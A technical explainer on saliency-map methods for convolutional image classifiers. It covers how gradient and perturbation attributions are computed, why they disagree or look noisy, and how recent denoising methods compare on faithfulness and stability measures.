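# Limits of saliency maps for explaining convolutional image classifiers

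## How a saliency map is computed

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an input image by its importance to a classifier's output. Each score is called an attribution. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the image, so a user who receives the label "greyhound" also sees coloured patches where the scores are highest. Most of the classic work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models that slide small learned filters over the image in successive layers. People wanted a visual explanation because a CNN has millions of learned numbers, none of which comes with a description.

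The basic methods are about a decade old. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed a map from the derivatives of a class score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) built a coarser map from a late layer of the network. All three approaches remain in wide use. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) rank the family that includes Grad-CAM among the most widely used kinds of visual explanation and review 57 papers that produce, refine or test such maps.

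### The classifier

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a 7 × 7 pixel patch of weights. The network moves each filter across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The results form a grid called the filter's feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern.

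The network then applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which turns negative responses into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Max pooling keeps only the largest response in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. The second layer slides its own filters over the 96 smaller feature maps, and this continues through five convolutional layers. Zeiler and Fergus found that units in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to things like dog faces, and those in the fifth to entire objects in varying poses. The final grid is only 6 × 6, but each cell holds the responses of 256 filters.

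Fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before, turn those 9,216 numbers into one raw score per class. That score is the logit, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. The softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

A class's probability can rise because its own logit rises or because the other classes' logits fall. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for this reason, and Selvaraju and colleagues also start from the logit. Methods that hide parts of the image more often record the probability.

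Training sets the weights. Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, going through them 70 times in 12 days on one graphics card. For each batch of photographs, the training program measures the error, calculates how it would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation finds all these rates of change at once by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards, one layer at a time. At a convolution, the rates pass back through the same filter, flipped. At a max-pooling step, they pass only to the position that held the maximum, and at a ReLU, only through units whose input was positive.

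Backpropagation can continue back to the input pixels. With the weights held fixed, it gives the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel value.

### Maps from gradients

That rate of change is the **input gradient**, the simplest saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^{T}x + b$, where the size of each weight plainly measures how much its pixel matters. A CNN is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

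$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

To compute a saliency map, one runs the image through the network, picks a class, and backpropagates its logit to the pixels. This takes a single backward pass and gives each pixel three gradient values, one per colour channel. The map shows the largest absolute value of the three, so a bright pixel is one where a tiny change of colour would change the logit a lot.

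**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Multiplying by the input changes what the score means. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that forecasts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money raises the forecast far more in the second investment. If the person has put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the products are 10,500 and 1,000, and the first investment accounts for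 most of the forecast. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, and both are correct for this model.

**Integrated gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs one more ingredient, a baseline: a reference image $x'$ that stands for the features being absent. For photographs they use a black image. The method fades the picture in from black to full brightness, computes the input gradient at each stage, averages, and multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value:

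$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice a sum over 20 to 300 stages replaces the integral. The attributions of all the pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it doubles as a test of the arithmetic: if the total falls short, the sum needs more stages. (The original definition uses the network's probability where this one has the logit. The formula works for either.)

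**SmoothGrad** is an add-on to other gradient methods more than a method of its own. Input gradients tend to be noisy, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average them over many slightly altered copies of the image. If $M_c(x)$ is the original map,

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

where each $\varepsilon_k$ is fresh random noise from a normal distribution. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the image's range of values gave the best-looking maps, and that going beyond about 50 copies made little visible difference.

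**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues devised it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show which part of an image activates a given unit. Ordinary backpropagation blocks a signal at a ReLU when the unit's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it when the returning signal is negative. For example, if four ReLU units have inputs 2, 3, −1 and −4, and returning signals 0.5, −0.7, 0.9 and −0.2, ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.5, −0.7, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, because only the first unit has both a positive input and a positive returning signal. The maps are sharp, but their values are no longer derivatives of anything the network computes, and Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

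**Grad-CAM** stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its units respond to high-level content, such as parts of objects, while its feature maps still keep a rough record of where in the image that content lies. The fully connected layers afterwards lose the record. For a class $c$ and feature maps $A^k$, the method first averages the gradient over all $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives that map one weight:

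$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the feature maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 6 scores −1.2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a class-discriminative map, which separates the evidence for one class from the evidence for another, so they drop the negative cells, which they expect to belong to other classes in the picture.

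A Grad-CAM map has the same height and width as the feature maps. For VGG-16, a standard CNN of the time, that is 14 × 14 cells, each covering a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Software then smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. An older method, class activation mapping, produces a similar map using the classifier's own weights, but it works only on networks that compute class scores directly from averaged feature maps. Grad-CAM also works on CNNs without that design. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided-backpropagation map.

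### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. They don't need gradients, and most don't need access to the network's internal workings.

Occlusion is the oldest of them and the easiest to explain. Cover a region with a fill value such as grey, run the network again, and take the drop in the output as the region's score:

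$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{region hidden}})$$

When Zeiler and Fergus covered a Pomeranian's face with a square in a photograph of the dog with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball". The square's size and fill value both affect the scores.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which first cuts the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar colour. It greys out random subsets of superpixels, collects the network's output for each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the set of superpixels left visible. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the linear model is limited to a few superpixels, ten in the paper's image example. Each superpixel's attribution is its fitted weight in the linear model. In 2016, producing one explanation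 for Google's Inception network took around ten minutes.

RISE covers the image with random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw grids of 7 × 7 cells, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, stretch the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. With $N$ masks $m_k$, network output $f$ and average mask value $p$, the score of pixel $i$ is

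$$\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_k)\, m_{k,i}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a plainer reading: leaving aside the smooth edges of the masks, the score is the average output over the masks that keep the pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another standard CNN, against the single backward pass of an input gradient.

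### One function, different scores

A function of one variable is enough to make these methods disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

with input $x = 2$ and baseline 0. Below 1 the function simply equals $x$. From 1 upwards it stays at 1, however large $x$ becomes. So moving from the baseline to the input raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only thing that could have raised it.

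| Method | Calculation | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | slope of f at 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × average slope between 0 and 2 = 2 × ½ | 1 |
| Occlusion | f(2) − f(0) = 1 − 0 | 1 |

The input gradient is zero because the function is flat at 2, so multiplying the gradient by the input also gives zero. Integrated gradients follows a path from the baseline that crosses the slope between 0 and 1, so its result includes the function's rise of 1. Approximating the integral with five equal steps gives 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96. SmoothGrad's result is still close to zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from 0 to 2, only about 6 noisy copies in 1,000 land on the slope, and the average gradient is about 0.006.

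This is called saturation, when a feature has a large effect overall but a small change in it has almost none. If $x$ is the strength of the stripes in a photograph of a tiger cat, fading the stripes slightly leaves the output unchanged, while removing them lowers it from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues had already given a similar case with two inputs, where moving both from 0 to −1 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, but both gradients at the end point are zero. Deep networks contain many ReLUs, so these flat stretches are not limited to toy examples.

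A zero gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to a feature, but it does not measure what the feature contributed compared with its absence. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* sorts methods roughly along this line, between those that use only the gradient and those that divide up the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference image.

Integrated gradients and occlusion can give different scores when a function has more than one variable. With one variable and the same baseline, they must agree, because completeness requires the integrated gradients score to equal the change in output, which is also what occlusion measures. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it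 the whole output, 1, and gives $x_2$ zero. Occlusion gives 1 to each, because setting either variable to zero reduces the minimum to zero, so its scores add up to twice the output. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each variable's effect over every order in which the variables could switch from baseline to input, and gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own split to the Shapley one is "somewhat subjective".

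As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a prediction is one number but each input needs its own attribution score, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the same prediction. Each method uses an assumption to choose one set. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state them beside it.

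### What a reader may want from a map

Someone looking at a heatmap may want to know what this network's output depends on, what in the data predicts the label, or what a person would point to. These questions are easy to confuse. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that a cow classifier might use the grass. An engineer checking the classifier needs to know whether its output would change without the grass. The association between grass and the label "cow" is a property of the photographs, and grass could appear in nearly every cow photograph without a given network using it. A person asked to mark the cow will outline the animal regardless of whether grass predicts the label or the network uses it.

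The formulas above use a network, an image and sometimes a baseline or a set of masks, but no dataset statistics or human outlines. They can therefore directly address the network's output, and a map is faithful when its scores match what that output depends on, whether or not they look sensible to people. Finding out what predicts the label requires counting in the data. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attributions from causal effects, which require assumptions about how the data came about that authors rarely state.

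Agreement between saliency maps and human annotations is relatively easy to measure, and researchers have measured it from the start. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a 2013 contest for drawing boxes around objects. Their error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a network trained only on image labels, without boxes; the winner's was 29.9%. Input gradients evidently contain considerable information about where objects are. But scoring maps against boxes can penalise a faithful map. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that if a network recognises cars partly by the road, a map that correctly marks the road loses points. Eshghi and colleagues therefore list faithfulness and localisation, the match with human boxes or outlines, as separate criteria.

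Petsiuk and colleagues also give a case in which human outlines are no help, because ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep and there was no cow to outline. The RISE map for "sheep" marked the white animals and the map for "cow" marked a black one, so the researchers suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

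## Why input gradients are noisy and how noise changes the ranking of pixels

An input gradient map of a photograph usually looks like speckle. Bright pixels cluster loosely around the object, but many are scattered over plain background, and pixels with high scores are often next to pixels with scores near zero. This noise matters because people rank pixels by brightness and assume that the output depends most on the brightest ones.

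Researchers have proposed several causes for two kinds of irregularity in input gradients. The gradient can vary erratically from pixel to pixel within one image, which produces the visible speckle. The gradient at a given pixel can also change erratically when the image changes slightly, which a single map doesn't show.

### Gradients that jump when the image changes

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. While the same units stay active, the output is a linear function of the pixels, so the gradient is constant. When a change in the image switches a unit on or off, the gradient jumps. The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so the jumps can be very close together in a deep network.

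*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how the gradient changes between nearby inputs in networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the gradient was computed at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, each unit switches on at some point along the line and adds its weight to the gradient from there. The gradient therefore moves like a random walk, and nearby inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

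The researchers compared architectures using the autocorrelation of their gradients, which is the correlation between the gradients at two inputs a given distance apart, averaged over 20 runs. In shallow plain networks, it falls slowly with distance, as it does for a random walk. As plain networks get deeper, it quickly comes to resemble that of white noise, which is zero at every distance except zero. Residual networks, whose skip connections add each block's input to its output, lose correlation more slowly with depth. At 50 layers, some correlation remained, while the gradients of a plain network of the same depth were indistinguishable from white noise. When the researchers also scaled down the learned branch of each block, the gradients of even the 50-layer residual network behaved much like a random walk.

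The explanation comes from counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output on which every unit is active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through the paths that both inputs activate. Suppose each input activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. With $N$ units in each of $L$ layers, an input has $(N/2)^L$ active paths and shares $(N/4)^L$ of them with the other input, so the correlation is

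$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

The correlation is about 0.001 at 10 layers and $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at 24 layers. A skip connection gives both inputs a shared route around each block, which raises the correlation to $(3/4)^L$, but this still shrinks exponentially with depth $L$. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and a factor $\beta$ on the learned branch, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For a residual network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 1$.

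Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in CNNs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the gradients of 256 images. In two-layer networks, groups of images had visibly similar gradients. At 50 layers, the residual network still showed this structure, but the plain network did not.

This analysis does not fully explain speckled heatmaps. It applies to networks before training, and the researchers expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. It also describes how the gradient changes between inputs, so it predicts differences between the maps of similar images but not between neighbouring pixels in one map. ResNet-50 also gives noisy maps, despite its skip connections.

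### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLU

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that people had built many methods on the saturation and discontinuity explanations without testing either, and proposed another cause. A ReLU passes on any positive response, whether or not the feature behind it is relevant to the class. If filters respond to background texture, their units stay active, and backpropagation sends a signal through them to the background pixels.

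In their first test, Kim and colleagues trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 after overwriting the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values. The patch carries no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed. The input gradient was still clearly above zero inside the patch, and they concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful".

That word is somewhat too strong. In the measured version of the experiment, the patch was identical in every image. Because those pixels never varied during training, nothing in training pushed the output to become insensitive to them, and the gradient there may be a correct derivative. The experiment does show that a network can be sensitive to pixels that are useless for the task.

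For the second test, they outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images. They then blanked out background or object responses inside the network, a few at a time, and recorded how far the correct class's logit exceeded the highest of the other nine. Blanking object responses reduced this lead far more than blanking background responses. Yet in the feature maps, the filters seemed to let background and object features through about equally often. They judged this by eye and left the counting to future work. They also observed that background signals start small in the late layers and grow as backpropagation multiplies them at each layer on the way to the pixels.

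To reduce noise, RectGrad lets a signal back through a unit only if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. Suppose four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and returning signals 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. Ordinary backpropagation lets the first three signals through, guided backpropagation the first two, and RectGrad with a threshold of 10 only the second. RectGrad's maps are clean, but it discards the third signal, even though that unit has the largest effect on the output.

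RectGrad improved the ranking on one measure. Kim and colleagues blanked the lowest-scored pixels in every image, retrained the CNN and averaged its error over several fractions of blanked pixels. The average error was 0.338 with RectGrad's ranking and 0.444 with a random ranking. The input gradient (0.446) and SmoothGrad (0.444) did no better than the random ranking.

### Checkerboards from max-pooling and strides

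Max-pooling creates speckle directly. When a gradient of 4 passes back to a 2 × 2 block of cells, the cell with the largest value receives all of it, whereas average-pooling would give each cell 1. After several pooling layers, the gradient consists of isolated spikes.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this noise with a Fourier transform, which splits a map into smooth components and finely alternating ones. Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods had more power in the fine components than maps from perturbation methods such as RISE. They then traced the gradient back through a ResNet-50 and found that the share of fine detail rose sharply at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern comes largely from the architecture. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the fine detail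 in the gradient. VGG-16 behaved the same way.

Convolutions that move in steps of two pixels leave a similar pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Because the filter moves two pixels at a time, its positions never overlap, and each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. If the output is the sum of all responses, three pixels in every block of four have a gradient of 1 and the fourth has −1, whatever the image contains.

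Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the gradient's fine detail carries information by using the gradient to predict how the network's output changes when the input changes slightly. They removed more and more of the fine components and compared the predictions with the network's real output. For the small changes they tried, the filtered gradients predicted almost as well as the full one, so the fine detail added very little. Gradients that were shuffled, set to zero or replaced with random numbers did worse.

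### How SmoothGrad's noise setting picks a frequency band

A function of two pixels shows how a correct gradient can give a useless ranking:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

Let both pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Changing $x_2$ moves the output by at most 0.02, because the sine stays between −1 and 1. But at $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is (1, 10), so a gradient map would rank the second pixel above the first, with ten times the score.

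The slope of 10 is correct, but only over a very small range. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.0039 apart. Raising $x_2$ by one level would raise the output by 0.039 if the slope stayed at 10, but the output actually falls by 0.007 because the wave has already passed its peak.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) generalise this kind of case in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They treat the output's dependence on a pixel as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how quickly the output rises and falls as one pixel goes from dark to light, rather than how quickly values change across the image, as in the work on max-pooling. However, they found that fine spatial patterns are more likely to have high frequencies in this sense too.

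Take one wave, $A\sin(kx)$, where a larger $k$ means a quicker wave. Its derivative is

$$kA\cos(kx)$$

so differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency. A quick, shallow ripple can outscore a slow, deep swing for this reason alone.

SmoothGrad averages this derivative over random noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The cosine of a sum splits into two terms:

$$\cos(kx + k\varepsilon) = \cos(kx)\cos(k\varepsilon) - \sin(kx)\sin(k\varepsilon)$$

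The last term averages to zero, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. The average of $\cos(k\varepsilon)$ for normally distributed noise is $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$. SmoothGrad's result for the wave is therefore

$$k\,e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}\,A\cos(kx)$$

The factor $k$ suppresses low frequencies and the exponential suppresses high ones, leaving a band centred on $k = 1/\sigma$. At the 10% noise level that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, the centre is $k = 10$, which corresponds to a wave that completes one cycle over about 63% of the brightness range. With less noise, the band moves to higher frequencies.

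In the example, the first pixel's score is always 1, because averaging doesn't change the slope of a straight line. The second pixel's score is $10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$.

| Noise σ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input gradient) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 6.07 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | practically 0 |

The two pixels swap ranks at a noise level of about 0.0021. Only a setting of the explanation method has changed, while the network and the image are the same.

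These averages are exact, but an average over the usual 50 noisy copies also has random error. At noise of 0.01 or more, each copy gives the second pixel a slope anywhere between −10 and 10, and the average of 50 such slopes has a standard error of about 1, as large as the first pixel's score. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies.

Reversals like this don't need such an extreme function. If two waves have equal height and frequencies $k_1 < k_2$, both measured where they are steepest, the quicker one scores higher until

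$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\ln(k_2/k_1)}{k_2^2 - k_1^2}$$

and lower from there on. For frequencies of 10 and 100 and height 1, the scores are 9.95 and 60.65 at noise 0.01, and 9.56 and 1.11 at noise 0.03.

Mehrpanah and colleagues state the reversal as a theorem about SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that squares each noisy gradient before averaging. Their proof is flawed because it damps rapid oscillations as if the method averaged the gradients before squaring them. In the example above, the squared slope of the ripple is $100\cos^2(1000\varepsilon)$, which averages to about 50 at noise 0.01 and stays there however much noise one adds. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so the second pixel stays ranked first. The formula above proves the reversal for ordinary SmoothGrad, but the squared variant needs a better argument. In practice, the squared maps that Mehrpanah and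 colleagues made of the same photographs for ResNet-50 do look quite different at different noise levels.

Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as the exact gradient of another function, the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the image. On this view no noise level is wrong, because the map at each level explains a different averaged classifier. More noise makes the map more stable but less specific to the image. The danger is that people choose the noise level by looking at the maps. Smilkov and colleagues recommended the range where the maps looked best to them, and Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that users are tempted to adjust the level until the map agrees with what they already believe.

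### Whether high-gradient pixels are the predictive ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger input gradients carry more information about the class. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the input gradient. They then made two datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels of each image (say, the top 10%) and the other keeping the same share of bottom-ranked pixels, with the rest set to zero. They trained a new network of the same architecture on each dataset and subtracted the test accuracy of the bottom-ranked network from that of the top-ranked one. The difference is positive if the assumption holds and zero on average if the ranking is random.

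They ran this on four datasets, with shares from 5% to 100% and five runs for each network and share:

| Dataset | Network | Top-ranked minus bottom-ranked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | two hidden layers, fully connected | positive at every share below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | two hidden layers, fully connected | about the same as a random ranking for most shares |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative when keeping under 40% of pixels |
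| ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | negative when keeping under 40% of pixels |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the pixels with the smallest gradients distinguished the classes better than those with the largest. For networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful on all four datasets.

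The ranking comes from the original network's gradients, but the test uses retrained networks, so it measures which pixels can predict the label, and the original network might rely on different pixels. Shah and colleagues also tried the comparison without retraining and found broadly similar but less consistent results, especially when few pixels were left.

The BlockMNIST dataset was designed so that researchers would know which pixels matter. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is at the top or the bottom with equal probability. Networks trained on this dataset reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the pattern block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. Their input gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks.

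Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which a gradient map marks where the class evidence lies in other training images as well as in this one. To test this explanation, they trained networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients of these networks were concentrated on the digit, and the pattern block stayed dark.

They also proved the effect for a simplified dataset, in which each input has $d$ blocks and the signal appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. For a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has exactly the same size on every block in the first half and is zero on the second half. Its gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes matter from blocks that never do, but it cannot identify which block carries the signal in a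 given input. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way on inputs of ten single-number blocks. It classified every test case correctly, and its gradient gave equal weight to all five blocks that could carry the signal.

This happens because a network that must recognise a digit in either position has to respond to strokes in both, so adding a faint stroke to the pattern block can shift its logit. The gradient measures this sensitivity, not the block's contribution to the prediction, which was almost nothing here.

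### Noise as real sensitivity

Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the specks may be genuine. As Kim and colleagues describe the idea, pixels that look randomly scattered may be crucial to the network's decision. If so, the scattered look would be a property of the network rather than a defect in the map.

Some of the noise must accurately reflect how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, because the input gradient is an exact derivative. When max-pooling passes the whole gradient to one cell in a 2×2 block, that is the only cell in the block where a tiny change would affect the output. The resulting checkerboard pattern therefore correctly describes the network's local behavior for that input.

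Herdt and colleagues have some evidence that these differences matter over larger changes too. They replaced all but the first of a network's stride-two convolutions with a smoother substitute trained to imitate the original layers. The checkerboards faded, and the ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. They then scored maps with the deletion and insertion measures of Petsiuk and colleagues. Deletion removes pixels from the highest-scored down, and a lower score is better because it means the output falls faster. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a higher score is better. For the smoother networks, insertion scores improved by 2.14% but deletion scores worsened by 11.8%. The researchers suggest that the original networks rely on fewer pixels because the strides give some pixels more weight than others. The result may not carry over to input gradients, because the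 maps came from hidden layers and from DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network instead of derivatives.

The filtering test by Muzellec and colleagues suggests the opposite, as does BlockMNIST, where the networks' predictions held up after a whole highlighted block was removed. The two sides can be reconciled. In the sine example, the slope of 10 is real but irrelevant to any change that an image file can record. Whether the same is true of a given speck in a real map depends on how far the slope continues as the pixel's value changes, which can't be determined from the gradient at one image. Finding out requires changing the pixel by a realistic amount and running the network again.

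### What recent denoising methods achieve

Based on their diagnosis, Muzellec and colleagues developed FORGrad, which removes spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. They choose the cut-off for each network and attribution method by maximising the insertion score minus the deletion score, and report the same measure on other images. For a ResNet-50, filtering raised this measure from 0.18 to 0.28 for the input gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. RISE scored 0.41 without filtering but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for the filtered input gradient. Filtering barely changed another measure, the correlation between the scores of random sets of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are blanked.

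Later methods are designed to avoid both the cut-off and the repeated noisy passes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) softens the on-off switching of units during the backward pass, using a formula instead of random sampling. A variant that refines the map over several steps does particularly well on infidelity, which measures how far the output changes predicted by a map differ from the actual changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose either a standard rule for choosing the noise level or an average of squared gradients over many levels. Neither requires the user to choose a noise level, but the second takes a lot of computation because it needs backward passes at every level.

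The most detailed recent comparison comes from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, follows the same path from a black image to the photograph as integrated gradients. At each stage it measures how much the output has changed and divides that change among the pixels. Pixel $i$, with gradient $g_i$, receives the share

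$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how equal the shares are. A high temperature makes them nearly equal, which limits the effect of a single spike in the gradient.

Across eleven classifiers, some of them CNNs, ERIG's gains depended heavily on the measure. On ImageNet photographs, its average lead over the next-best method was 0.44% on insertion, deletion and a related measure, about 28% on agreement with human outlines of the object, and about 55-fold on stability under small random changes to the image. In the results for one CNN, ResNet-101, these properties were only loosely related. IDGI, an earlier method in the comparison, divides the output change in proportion to the squared gradient.

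| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object outline (higher is better) | Noise score (higher means less noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 6.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 | 10.1 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 9.4 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 16.8 |

Each additional point on the noise score is a tenfold drop in noise variance. SmoothGrad's maps have over a thousand times less noise variance than those from integrated gradients and match the object's outline better, but they rank pixels much worse on insertion and deletion. The two methods differ in more than noise, since SmoothGrad's map has no baseline. IDGI has the best insertion and deletion scores but the worst overlap with the object.

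Part of ERIG's lead on noise and stability comes from how the measures are calculated. The noise formula and two of the three stability measures do not correct for the overall magnitude of the scores, so a map made of very small numbers does well on them. The third stability measure divides by the map's magnitude, and on it ERIG's lead over the next-best method in the main results shrinks to between 1.4-fold and 13-fold.

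ERIG also fails on the sine example. Let the image be (1, 0) and the baseline (0, 0). Only the first pixel, $x_1$, differs between them, and integrated gradients gives it the entire output change of 1. Under ERIG, the second pixel's squared gradient is 100 at every stage and the first pixel's is 1, so the second pixel receives the larger share at any temperature, although a higher temperature narrows the gap.

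Myana and colleagues warn that lower noise and better stability do not guarantee a faithful map, and their experiments with the temperature support this. Insertion and deletion scores and the overlap with outlines were best at a temperature of around 3, but the noise score kept improving as they raised the temperature further. In the limit, every pixel receives the same share, so the map is uniform and has no noise.

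## Why maps for different classes look alike

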